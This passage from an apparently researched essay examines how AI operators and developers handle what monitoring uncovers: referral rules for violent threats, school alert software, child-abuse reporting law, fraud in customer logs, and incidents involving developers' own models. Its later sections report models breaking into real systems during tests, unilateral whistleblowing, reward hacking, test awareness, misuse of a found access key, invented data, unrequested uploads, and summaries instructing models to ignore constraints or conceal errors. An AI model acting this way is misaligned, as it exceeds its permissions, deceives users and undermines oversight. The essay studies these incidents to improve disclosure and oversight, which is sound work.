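| 6. The company discloses what kinds of information it sends, and sends only what is necessary | Required | Microsoft names the kinds and promises "limited information", which may exceed the minimum |
| 7. The state separately controls any use of the conversation to punish the user | Recommended | Not assessed, because it is a task for the state |
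| 8. Users know the criteria and procedure in advance, and hear of a referral once the danger is over | Advance notice required, later notice recommended | Only OpenAI describes both its criteria and its procedure, and no company promises later notice |

The grade for imminence is the most debatable. All three sets of rules require some urgency, so by the study's usual logic imminence would be a required criterion. Cheon and colleagues lowered its grade because a strict rule would miss someone who had bought a gun and scouted a building but set no date. Their exception applies when the conversation shows concrete means and preparations, and a person has confirmed that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. This exception seems right, and it is narrower than OpenAI's flexible criteria, which do not require the user to have discussed the means.

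The sixth criterion can work against the user. Sending the police only the alarming messages keeps the rest of the conversation private, but the Brazilian farmer's lawyer objects to this kind of selection. A company should include enough of the surrounding conversation, including the chatbot's replies, for an investigator to recognise a joke or a story.

No company disclosed the specific facts that would lead it to make a referral. OpenAI's standard of "imminent and credible" describes a degree of risk, but users cannot tell from it whether buying a weapon or naming a school would count. Cheon and colleagues ask companies to disclose the deciding factors, such as target, means and timing, but not the detection algorithm. Companies might object that a published threshold would teach dangerous people what to leave out, but publishing these factors would reveal little because anyone planning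 an attack could already guess them.

OpenAI has the best result in the table, but only if its safety notice takes precedence over its privacy policy. The notice limits referrals to threats to life or safety, while the privacy policy also allows OpenAI to share information with governments to protect rights and property. Cheon and colleagues followed the notice because it deals specifically with referrals. OpenAI has not confirmed that reading, and the three evaluators at first read the privacy policy as the real limit. If the privacy policy governs, no company has limited its referrals to threats to life or safety. OpenAI could settle the matter by adding one sentence to its privacy policy.

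A larger weakness is that the study's three evaluators were also among its authors. They followed the same guidelines and applied criteria they had helped to write. Each judged 48 items. They agreed unanimously on 40 in the first round and on 41 (85%) after reconsidering seven, and a majority vote settled the rest. Agreement was lower on three required criteria: severity, information sent and advance notice. These accounted for all seven remaining disagreements, and the evaluators were unanimous on only 11 of their 18 items (61%). Outside readers who did not know which company had written each passage would provide a better test.

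Cheon and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among the evaluators does not mean the guidelines are sound, and that public documents may differ from what companies do. Anthropic's documents, for example, do not say that a person decides on referrals, yet the company's reviewers read the Florida woman's messages before contacting the authorities. The study is therefore good evidence that users cannot predict referrals, but weak evidence about how carefully companies make them.

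### Alerts from school software

Unlike chatbot companies, some American school districts have disclosed how many alerts they received and what came of them. The alerts come from software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers.

An Associated Press investigation published in August 2025 drew on such records. A company called Gaggle had sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. A little over a third therefore deserved some attention, a much higher share than a classifier alone would achieve for something as rare as a planned shooting. But the alerts also covered many less serious problems, and nobody can tell from the records how many pupils in danger the software missed.

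In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary examinations, about one for every seven alerts. Florida law allows the authorities to hold a person for up to 72 hours to assess whether they are a danger to themselves or others. The figures do not measure how many of the 72 examinations were needed. Being taken away for an unnecessary psychiatric examination is a serious harm to a child.

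The investigation also described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose offensive joke in an online chat with classmates set off her school's monitoring software. By her mother's account, the police arrested and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A 2023 state law requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately, which gives staff little chance to find out first whether a pupil meant the threat.

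Schools can respond more gently than OpenAI can. They know the pupil's name, can telephone a parent and often employ a counsellor, who could speak to the child within the hour. A duty to act on an alert would do less harm if it let schools have the counsellor speak to the child first, and required them to call the police only when the counsellor could not rule out immediate danger.

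## Illegal material and wrongdoing by others

American law requires an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes the reports available to the police. No comparable duty covers most other crimes that a monitor might reveal, such as fraud by a customer's staff. Operators have to borrow rules for those cases from employment law and from professions that handle other people's secrets.

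### A duty to report but not to search

Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a provider to report an apparent offence "as soon as reasonably possible" after gaining actual knowledge of it. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for the first failure and up to $1 million for each later one. The section does not require providers to monitor anyone or search for offences.

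The law defines "provider" with terms from the Stored Communications Act, so the doubt about whether that Act covers chatbots applies to this law too. AI companies report anyway, and OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025.

Congress has a constitutional reason for not requiring scanning. As with a broad duty to warn, a court might treat compulsory scanning as a government search under the Fourth Amendment. Such a search generally needs a warrant, and no judge could issue one for every user's files. Courts can exclude evidence from an unlawful search, so compulsory scanning could help guilty people escape conviction.

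Government pressure short of a command may also turn a private search into a government search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways because federal regulations strongly encouraged the tests. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022) explains that several appeals courts have distinguished section 2258A from those regulations, reasoning that a duty to report does not make a scan that a company chose to run a government search. Courthouse News reports that Wisconsin's Supreme Court unanimously reached the same conclusion about Google's scanning.

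A federal appeals court held in 2016 that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a governmental entity or agent. NCMEC therefore avoids telling companies what to look for, because its advice might make them government agents too.

Appeal courts also disagree about whether the police need a warrant to open a reported file that nobody at the company has viewed. Such reports are common because hash-matching lets software report a file without an employee seeing it. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026), the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits require a warrant and the Fifth and Sixth do not. In *United States v. Lowers*, the Fourth Circuit found the search unlawful but upheld the conviction because the later evidence was only remotely connected to the search. Companies still have a good reason to look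 at a file before reporting it, and doing so also catches mistakes.

Legislators have considered extending this model to other crimes. Park (2025) examines the Cooper Davis Act, a bill that would require providers to report suspected drug offences to federal law enforcement and forbid them from deliberately blinding themselves to such offences. Park points out that drug crimes depend heavily on context. An abuse image is usually illegal whoever holds it, whereas a message about pills may come from a dealer, a patient or a novelist. The ban on deliberate blindness would also push companies towards large-scale scanning, worsening the Fourth Amendment problem.

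### How well the system works

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 of them, or one in 400, because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. Just over 300 companies submitted reports, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total.

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of the system. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* summarises its findings from interviews with 66 people in industry, law enforcement and civil society. Many interviewees considered the CyberTipline enormously valuable, and it leads to rescues and arrests. But police officers could not tell which reports to investigate first. Two reports might each describe one person uploading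 one image, and only an investigation would show that one of the uploaders was abusing a child.

Companies made this harder by leaving fields blank, often because executives would not assign engineers to automate filling them in. Some reports concerned images that people had shared widely out of outrage or as a bad joke. Companies could tick a box marking these images as memes, but when they didn't, officers had to work through each one. By the time officers followed up on a promising report, the company had often deleted the evidence, which it was required to keep for only 90 days.

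Two weeks after the study appeared, the U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, extended that period to a year. It also raised the fines and made companies report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. In 2025 reports of enticement rose by 158% to 1.4 million, and reports of trafficking rose by 323%. NCMEC attributes much of the growth in trafficking reports to the new duty, though some of the increase may reflect more crime.

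The quality of reports did not keep up. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) cites NCMEC's complaint that nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on enticement and trafficking had problems with consistency and quality. Law enforcement could not pursue many of them. Where officers gave feedback on Snapchat's reports, they found over 80% unusable. Only 4% of Grindr's reports contained any location information.

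None of this necessarily broke the law, because section 2258A leaves the contents of a report to the provider's "sole discretion". Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to eight companies in April 2026 demanding explanations. By August, NCMEC had told him that all eight had significantly improved, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Grindr, for example, had resubmitted about 7,000 reports with better location data. The committee's summary does not give the share of reports that police can now use, and the companies' reporting could get worse again once Grassley stops pressing them. Congress could prevent that by requiring companies to include whatever location and account details they already hold.

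### Amazon's million reports

Before Amazon trains its AI models on data from the public web, it scans the data for known child sexual abuse images. The images it finds are secondary findings in the Bioethics Commission's terms, because Amazon deliberately looks for them alongside its main work. In 2025 the scans produced more than a million reports to the CyberTipline. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, quotes the CyberTipline's director, Fallon McNulty, calling the reports "inactionable".

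The reports identified neither a suspect nor a source for the images. Amazon said it lacked these details because of how it obtained the data. But Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* relays NCMEC's complaint that the reports did not even include the file or its digital fingerprint. Without either, nobody could check whether an image was illegal or ask a website to remove it.

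After employees reviewed the matches, Amazon (2026) told Grassley that 1,093,671 of the 1,098,047 reports were false positives and that it had retracted them. The other 4,376, about one in 250, were correct. Hash-matching can be very accurate, but some versions also match similar images, and a loose threshold then matches unrelated ones. Amazon had chosen what it called an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. NCMEC learned of the false positives only in January 2026.

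The law made this a fairly safe choice for Amazon. A provider risks a large fine if it knowingly fails to report, has broad immunity if it reports something by mistake, and need not include any details. The burden of a false report falls on NCMEC and the police. It is doubtful that Amazon had actual knowledge of an offence when its software was wrong 99.6% of the time, so section 2258A probably did not require most of these reports. Amazon now has a person confirm each detection from the public web before reporting it, and includes the source address.

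The reports also misled the public, because the CyberTipline's form has a single "Generative AI" box that companies tick both for images created by AI and for real images in training data. In mid-2025, news coverage treated 380,000 of Amazon's reports as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Amazon later confirmed that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. A regulator that counts referrals without recording what each one concerns could make the same mistake about chatbots.

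Outside researchers who come across such material have less guidance than Amazon had. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI models and found that only one gave advice on child sexual abuse material. The usual advice to attach evidence is dangerous here because possessing or sending the images can be a crime.

### A father's photographs

Human review does not prevent every mistake. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Kashmir Hill reported the case in *The New York Times* in 2022, identifying him only as Mark. His phone copied the pictures to Google, where software designed to detect new abuse images flagged them. Unlike hash-matching, such software can find unidentified victims, but it has to distinguish abuse from innocent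 pictures.

Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the pictures, and it reported him. He lost his email, his contacts and his phone number. The police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and files, and concluded that no crime had occurred. When the investigator tried to contact him, neither his phone number nor his email worked. Google refused to restore the account even after the police cleared him.

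Google normally had an employee check, but an employee looking at the picture could not see the nurse's request. Under the Fourth Circuit's broad reading of "apparent" in *Lowers*, the report was defensible because its purpose was to let someone with more information investigate. Google also chose to close the account permanently, which section 2258A did not require.

A company could let the user explain before making a ban permanent. This should add little risk, because suspending the account already alerts a real abuser and the company must preserve the reported material for a year. It should also reopen the case when the police find no crime, so that its reviewers learn of their mistakes and innocent users can get their accounts back.

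### When an employer finds a clue

Section 2258A depends on actual knowledge, but an employer can have a duty to investigate once it has a strong enough clue. The leading example is *Doe v. XYC Corp.*, a 2005 New Jersey appeals court decision sometimes cited as *Doe v. XYZ Corp.* Computer staff reviewing a company's logs noticed that an accountant was visiting pornographic websites at work. Managers told him to stop but did not investigate properly, and one manager told the computer staff not to look at individual employees' internet use. A supervisor later checked the accountant's computer and saw a site whose name suggested child pornography.

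The accountant was secretly photographing his ten-year-old stepdaughter at home. He sent some of the pictures to a child pornography site from his work computer. After his arrest, the girl's mother sued the company. A trial judge dismissed the claim, and the appeal court revived it, reasoning roughly as follows:

1. An employer must take reasonable care to control employees who use its premises or equipment to harm others, if it can control them and knows or should know that it needs to.
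2. The company could monitor the accountant's computer, and its policy told staff that it might.
3. It knew enough to suspect child pornography, and a proper investigation would have confirmed it.
4. It therefore had a duty to investigate and then to stop him, by dismissing him, reporting him to the police or both.

The court held that the accountant had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his use of the computer, so his privacy did not prevent the company from acting. It did not find the company liable, because a jury still had to decide whether acting sooner would have prevented harm to the girl. The decision binds only New Jersey courts, but its reasoning applies easily to an employer's agent monitor. If a log suggests that an employee is using the company's AI agent to harm someone, an instruction not to read further would probably not protect the company.

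The employer had to follow up on what its staff had already seen, but it did not have to search every computer for crimes. The same rule would suit most AI monitoring, because it would stop operators from ignoring warnings but would not require them to read everything.

### The accountants' rule

Accountants often find signs of crime while doing other work. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants has had a standard for this, *Responding to Non-Compliance with Laws and Regulations*, since July 2017. It applies when an accountant comes across an actual or suspected breach of laws relevant to the client's business. It does not require accountants to search for breaches, and it excludes trivial matters and personal misconduct unrelated to the business.

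An auditor who suspects a breach has to:

1. understand what happened;
2. raise it with managers at the right level, and with the board where appropriate, avoiding anyone who seems to be involved;
3. advise them to correct it, prevent it from happening again and report it where the law or the public interest requires;
4. judge whether their response is adequate;
5. decide whether to do more, such as resigning or telling an authority.

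Accountants doing other kinds of work follow a lighter version of these steps. Unless a law forbids it, the standard permits an accountant to tell an authority even when no law requires it. The standard does not treat this as violating confidentiality. The accountant should consider how much harm the breach of the law could do, whether an authority could act on the report, and whether the law protects the person making it. If a breach is imminent and would cause substantial harm, the accountant may go to the authority immediately.

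American accountants have less freedom to report wrongdoing to outsiders. The American Institute of CPAs adopted its own version of the rules, which generally forbids them to do so without the client's consent unless the law requires it.

### Fraud in a customer's files

Suppose an AI company runs an agent that processes invoices for a manufacturer, and monitors the agent for tampering with records. A reviewer reading a flagged log notices that a supplier has the same bank account as the manufacturer's purchasing manager.

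This could be embezzlement, but it could also be a typing error or an arrangement the directors approved. An accountant could examine the rest of the books and question the staff. The reviewer has one log and probably no training in fraud, so the AI company should not call the police. It should tell someone at the manufacturer who does not report to the purchasing manager. That person can investigate, and once the manufacturer knows, it may have the kind of duty the New Jersey court described.

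Telling the customer is an easy rescue, because it takes one message and reveals the customer's records only to the customer. The AI company should still limit what it sends, because the purchasing manager may be innocent. It should also stop the agent from paying the suspicious invoices until someone has checked them. American law rarely punishes a company just for keeping quiet about another person's fraud, but a company that knowingly helps carry out the fraud faces much greater legal risk.

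Reporting to outsiders is harder to justify. Business contracts usually require the AI company to keep a customer's data confidential unless the law compels disclosure. The Stored Communications Act's exception for evidence that a provider "inadvertently obtained" might permit a report to the police, but it would not necessarily excuse a breach of contract. OpenAI's safety notice and the criteria that Cheon and colleagues propose would both rule out a referral for ordinary fraud, but the other five companies they studied set no such limit.

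The American accountants' rule is a better default than the international one for AI companies, because their reviewers know less than accountants do. There should be an exception for serious physical harm, such as a falsified safety test for a product still on sale. The right recipient of a report depends on who seems responsible.

| What the reviewer sees | Whom to tell first | When to tell an outsider |
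|---|---|---|
| An employee seems to be stealing from the customer | A manager or compliance officer who is not involved | When the customer agrees or the law requires it |
| Senior managers seem to be deceiving investors | The board or its audit committee | When the law requires it |
| A safety test looks falsified | A senior manager, immediately | If the customer does not act in time to prevent serious harm |
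| The customer's owner is using the agent to defraud the public | Nobody at the customer, whose account the company should suspend | When the law requires or clearly permits it, after legal advice |
| Apparent child sexual abuse material | NCMEC, if the company is a "provider" | Immediately |

Most of this could go into the contract. The customer could name a contact for suspected wrongdoing and a second in case the first is a suspect. Both sides would then know what the operator will disclose, and to whom, before it finds anything. Contracts can also limit what the operator sees. According to its developer documentation in 2025, OpenAI let approved business customers keep their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs, but it still scanned their images for child abuse and kept suspected matches for manual review.

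### Why the agent should not report on its own

The agent in the invoice example might detect the shared bank account before any reviewer does. If it has access to email, it could write to the police itself. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model often locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police when it had evidence of serious wrongdoing, wide access to a computer and an instruction to act boldly.

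Companies have since told their models not to blow the whistle on their own initiative. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. Anthropic accepts that such reports could be right in principle, but it does not yet trust Claude's judgment and thinks society is not ready for them. OpenAI also told its models in 2025, through the Model Spec that sets out how they should behave, not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example. These rules apply only to the models, so Anthropic's staff could report two users to the police.

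The distinction is sound, because an operator can check a suspicion in ways an agent often can't. A reviewer can ask a colleague, call the customer or wait a day for a lawyer's advice. The agent may have only the files it is working on, and someone could plant a false invoice among them to make it accuse a rival. Thousands of customers also use the same model, so one recurring error could produce thousands of false accusations. If an operator makes a reckless report, the person accused can sue, and a court can examine who made the decision and why.

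Under this rule, some fraud will go unnoticed because operators read only a small share of agents' logs. Agents can reduce this problem without contacting outsiders. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude raise concerns and decline to continue, so the agent could refuse to pay the invoice and say why. But if the purchasing manager is the one giving it instructions, an explanation in the chat would warn the suspect. Customers should therefore give their agents a way to send such concerns to the compliance department.

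## Findings about the AI model itself

A monitor that checks an agent for sabotage may reveal that the agent has deceived a user or broken into someone's computer. Users' privacy is seldom at stake in such cases, but reporting the finding could drive away the developer's customers, invite lawsuits or help a competitor.

The developer is also often the only one who knows about a problem with its model. If it keeps quiet about a customer's embezzlement, a bank or an auditor may still notice, but nobody outside the company routinely sees its training records or internal test logs.

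A developer's duty to report its own model's behaviour also has a firmer basis than the duty of rescue. A developer whose model has broken into a company's database is more like someone who knocked the child into Singer's pond than a passer-by who did nothing to endanger the child. American law likewise distinguishes between people who create a danger and bystanders.

### Break-ins found in old test records

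In 2026 Anthropic discovered that four Claude models had entered real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Each test was a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

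The tests measured what the models could do, and nobody was systematically checking the records for attacks on outsiders. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test records, after the fact. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and from the longer assessment Anthropic published in September.

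| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April onwards | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model do so in separate tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing 141,006 test runs and stops its hacking tests |
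| 24 July | It identifies three of the four incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies the company that built the tests and the three affected organisations, one of which it has trouble reaching |
| 30 July | It publishes an account of the three incidents |
| August | It finds the January incident while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models |
| 9 September | It publishes its full assessment, having by then notified everyone affected |

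The affected organisations could not have been expected to report the incidents. The first two that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, although in the worst incident Opus 4.7 had obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of a company's live data. The target of the January break-in did not learn of it until at least six months later.

Anthropic found three incidents within two days of starting to look. This is a strong argument that developers have a duty to search at least the records of their own tests. The records already existed, searching them took little effort, and the search invaded no user's privacy, so Richardson's main objection to searching does not apply. Anthropic then waited over a weekend before telling the affected organisations. A company whose passwords are in a stranger's log should not have to wait three days to change them, even though that delay is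 short compared with the three months that had already passed.

The first search relied on an AI agent and missed the set of records that contained the January incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The break-ins are about as certain as any finding in this field, but Anthropic's explanation of them changed. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September it concluded that Claude had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. Researchers had shown other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident,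 the model had clearly acknowledged this about 1% of the time. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

Publishing in July was still right, because the affected organisations needed to know that someone had entered their systems, even without a theory of the model's motives. Developers should report what happened as soon as they confirm it, and label the explanation as provisional.

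### A model that recognised its tests

Developers publish a "system card" with most major models, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reports that in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated tester, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

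The company's interpretability researchers also searched the model's internal activity for signs it did not put into words. They compared this activity early and late in training, using scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, without deciding beforehand what kind of change to look for. Some patterns representing fake or suspicious content were among those that had grown the most. When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind and reran the tests, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

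In the Bioethics Commission's terms, the first of these steps produced a discovery finding, since the search had no particular target. The suppression experiment makes the finding persuasive. A pattern's label is only a researcher's interpretation, and even a purpose-built probe can fail on unfamiliar material. But if suppressing the pattern changes the model's behaviour, the pattern is probably involved in that behaviour.

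Anthropic disclosed the result to everyone at once in the card it published on the day it released the model. Withholding it would have been hard to defend, because the company was using the same tests to argue that the model was safe. A developer that publishes good test scores while knowing of evidence that undermines them misleads its customers, even if every score is accurate.

Interpretability evidence is often weaker than this. In its investigation of the break-ins, Anthropic used one tool that describes a model's activations in plain sentences and another that measures how closely those activations match the ones that typically precede a given word. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic places more trust in the model's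 written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions. Weak evidence from such tools should prompt further experiments, but it does not by itself justify accusing the model of lying.

### Errors in the training process

Sometimes the monitor's most important finding is a mistake by the developer. Much of a model's later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results. If a task has a loophole, the model may learn to collect the reward without doing the work, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

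In February 2026, Anthropic noticed during training that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. It has monitored its training for this kind of behavior since a 2025 model developed it and nobody noticed until late.

That spring Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. Developers try to avoid rewarding or penalising what a model writes while reasoning, because the model may then learn to hide its real reasoning. In April the company stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for reward hacking, broken instructions or other faults, and put them back only after repairs.

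In its account of the freeze, published on 31 August, Anthropic reported that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. Reviewers who are used to false alarms can evidently miss real problems in their own company's product as well as in users' conversations.

Some training tasks were certainly faulty, but their effects are less certain. Anthropic trained a separate model on 80 real tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the model it was trained from nor Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment shows that enough faulty tasks can produce a dangerous model. Anthropic suspects that the smaller number left in ordinary training contributed to the break-ins,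 but the experiment does not show that they caused them.

A faulty training task does not directly harm anyone outside the company, so it is less obvious whom to tell. Accidental training on the chain of thought matters most to people who use that reasoning as evidence, including outside evaluators and customers who run agent monitors. They should know before they rely on the model, because they might otherwise assume that reasoning with no signs of misbehavior is an accurate account of the model's thinking.

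### OpenAI's six reports

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports on unexpected or concerning model behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. *OpenAI披露六起模型“错位”事件* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes them. In one, a model answering a routine question about incomes in a Californian county found someone's access key in a public code repository and used it without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it invented some and attributed them to the requested source. In another, a model uploaded files to the internet without asking the user.

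Two of the reports concern the summaries a model writes of a long task so that it can continue the task later. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had added instructions to ignore its normal constraints. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model added instructions to conceal errors. An instruction in a summary affects the model for one task and does not change the model itself, so some outside developers thought this sounded more alarming than it was. Their correction is fair, but a user who receives invented data is still misled.

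OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will handle such cases. Any employee can flag one. The safety and alignment teams investigate it and then place it on one of three tracks: ready for disclosure, initial investigation or larger investigation. Disputes go to the Safety Advisory Group and then to the company's leaders. Legal and security duties to third parties take priority over the framework, so in principle the owner of the access key should not have to wait for a public report.

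The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases qualify. It is still better than leaving each team to decide, because an employee who spots a problem now knows where to take it.

### Who should be told

**Affected outsiders** have the strongest claim to be told. A company whose system a model has entered can change its passwords, and a user who has received invented figures can stop relying on them. Only they can take these steps, and telling them takes the developer little effort. The developer should do so as soon as it has confirmed the facts, even if it does not yet understand the cause.

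Regulators can compare incidents across companies and read details that would be dangerous to publish. They can require a company to fix a problem it would rather tolerate. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act give them only part of what they need, because most reporting duties depend on serious harm or a risk of catastrophe. The four Claude break-ins probably fell outside California's law, since nobody died or was injured. A lower threshold would be reasonable for unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Such events are rare and easy to define, so reports of them probably wouldn't overwhelm a regulator the way Amazon's false positives overwhelmed NCMEC.

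**Other developers** may have the same problem without knowing it. The best evidence for telling them comes from July 2026. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic began the search that uncovered its own. Anthropic then urged other laboratories to check their records. METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that any agent had hacked an outsider. All four Claude incidents occurred in tests built by one partner, so any other developer using the same tests would have had an urgent reason to inspect them.

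Developers can also find flaws in each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's systems, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's reasoning that no single team can think of every useful test. A weakness of private exchanges between competitors is that both may prefer to keep the results from customers.

**The public** has a claim because companies use safety records to win customers and influence legislation. Publication also lets independent researchers check a company's interpretation. Anthropic released the record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis, but withheld the rest to protect the affected organisations. This compromise is sensible because researchers need to know how the model behaved but not which companies it attacked.

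These groups' claims to be informed do not conflict much. The order in which the developer informs them matters more. Outsiders at risk should hear first, regulators at about the same time, and everyone else after that. A public announcement also reaches other developers, so they need a separate warning only when publication has to wait.

### Deadlines borrowed from software security

Security researchers faced a similar problem decades ago. Software makers often ignored private reports of flaws, while immediate publication helped attackers. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a fixed period, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw.

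Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If they release a fix in that time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker gets seven days. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports for many companies, normally allows 45 days.

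Three differences affect how well this carries over to AI models:

- The deadline works because the finder is independent of the maker. A developer that finds a flaw in its own model can start the clock, or stop it, without anyone noticing.
- Software makers can usually repair a specific flaw, whereas a model's bad habits may only become less frequent. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models still did so about 30% of the time.
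- Publishing a software flaw can tell attackers exactly what to exploit. The news that a model invented data or attacked the wrong company gives them much less, so there is less reason for delay.

A fixed deadline is therefore still useful, but it should not depend on a repair. A developer could commit to publishing the basic facts within 90 days of confirming a serious incident, with an extension only when publication would expose someone to attack. Anthropic published its first three incidents six days after identifying them, so 90 days is not an ambitious target. A deadline would make more difference to cases that need a long investigation, which could otherwise remain unpublished until no one had any questions left.

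Someone outside the company also has to know when the time limit began. The developer could send a short notice to a regulator, or to an evaluator who already works on site, on the day it confirms the incident.

### When an outside evaluator finds something unexpected

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), includes reporting incidents among the evaluators' tasks. Sam Altman then promised similar access at OpenAI, but the terms that followed differ considerably.

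Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms.

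| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, for six people | Selected models, tests and records, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
| Control of the report | METR decides what to publish | Transluce decides, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

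Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles also let it ask assessors to delay publication while it fixes problems. A delay is reasonable for a security hole, but when the finding is that a model deceives its users, it mainly benefits the company unless the company warns those users in the meantime.

A right to redact a report can matter as much as a right to veto it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its 5 November report, which estimated how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Readers could at least learn of the redaction from METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the four participating companies redacted nothing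 important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement is a valuable safeguard because readers can learn from it whether the missing material would change the result.

Transluce may also disclose when OpenAI's restrictions have affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain the limits of its work.

None of this fully covers a finding outside the agreed scope. Suppose Transluce is reading old training records to judge the quality of OpenAI's tests and notices that a model used only inside OpenAI has entered a hospital's network. Under the published terms, Transluce could raise this with its contact at OpenAI, with executives and with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted report. It could not publish the finding, and the terms mention no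 right to warn the hospital.

The restriction on internal models is the most worrying term. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before its release, and that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. One of Anthropic's four break-ins also involved an internal research model. OpenAI therefore lets Transluce examine the kind of model that may matter most but prevents it from telling the public what it finds.

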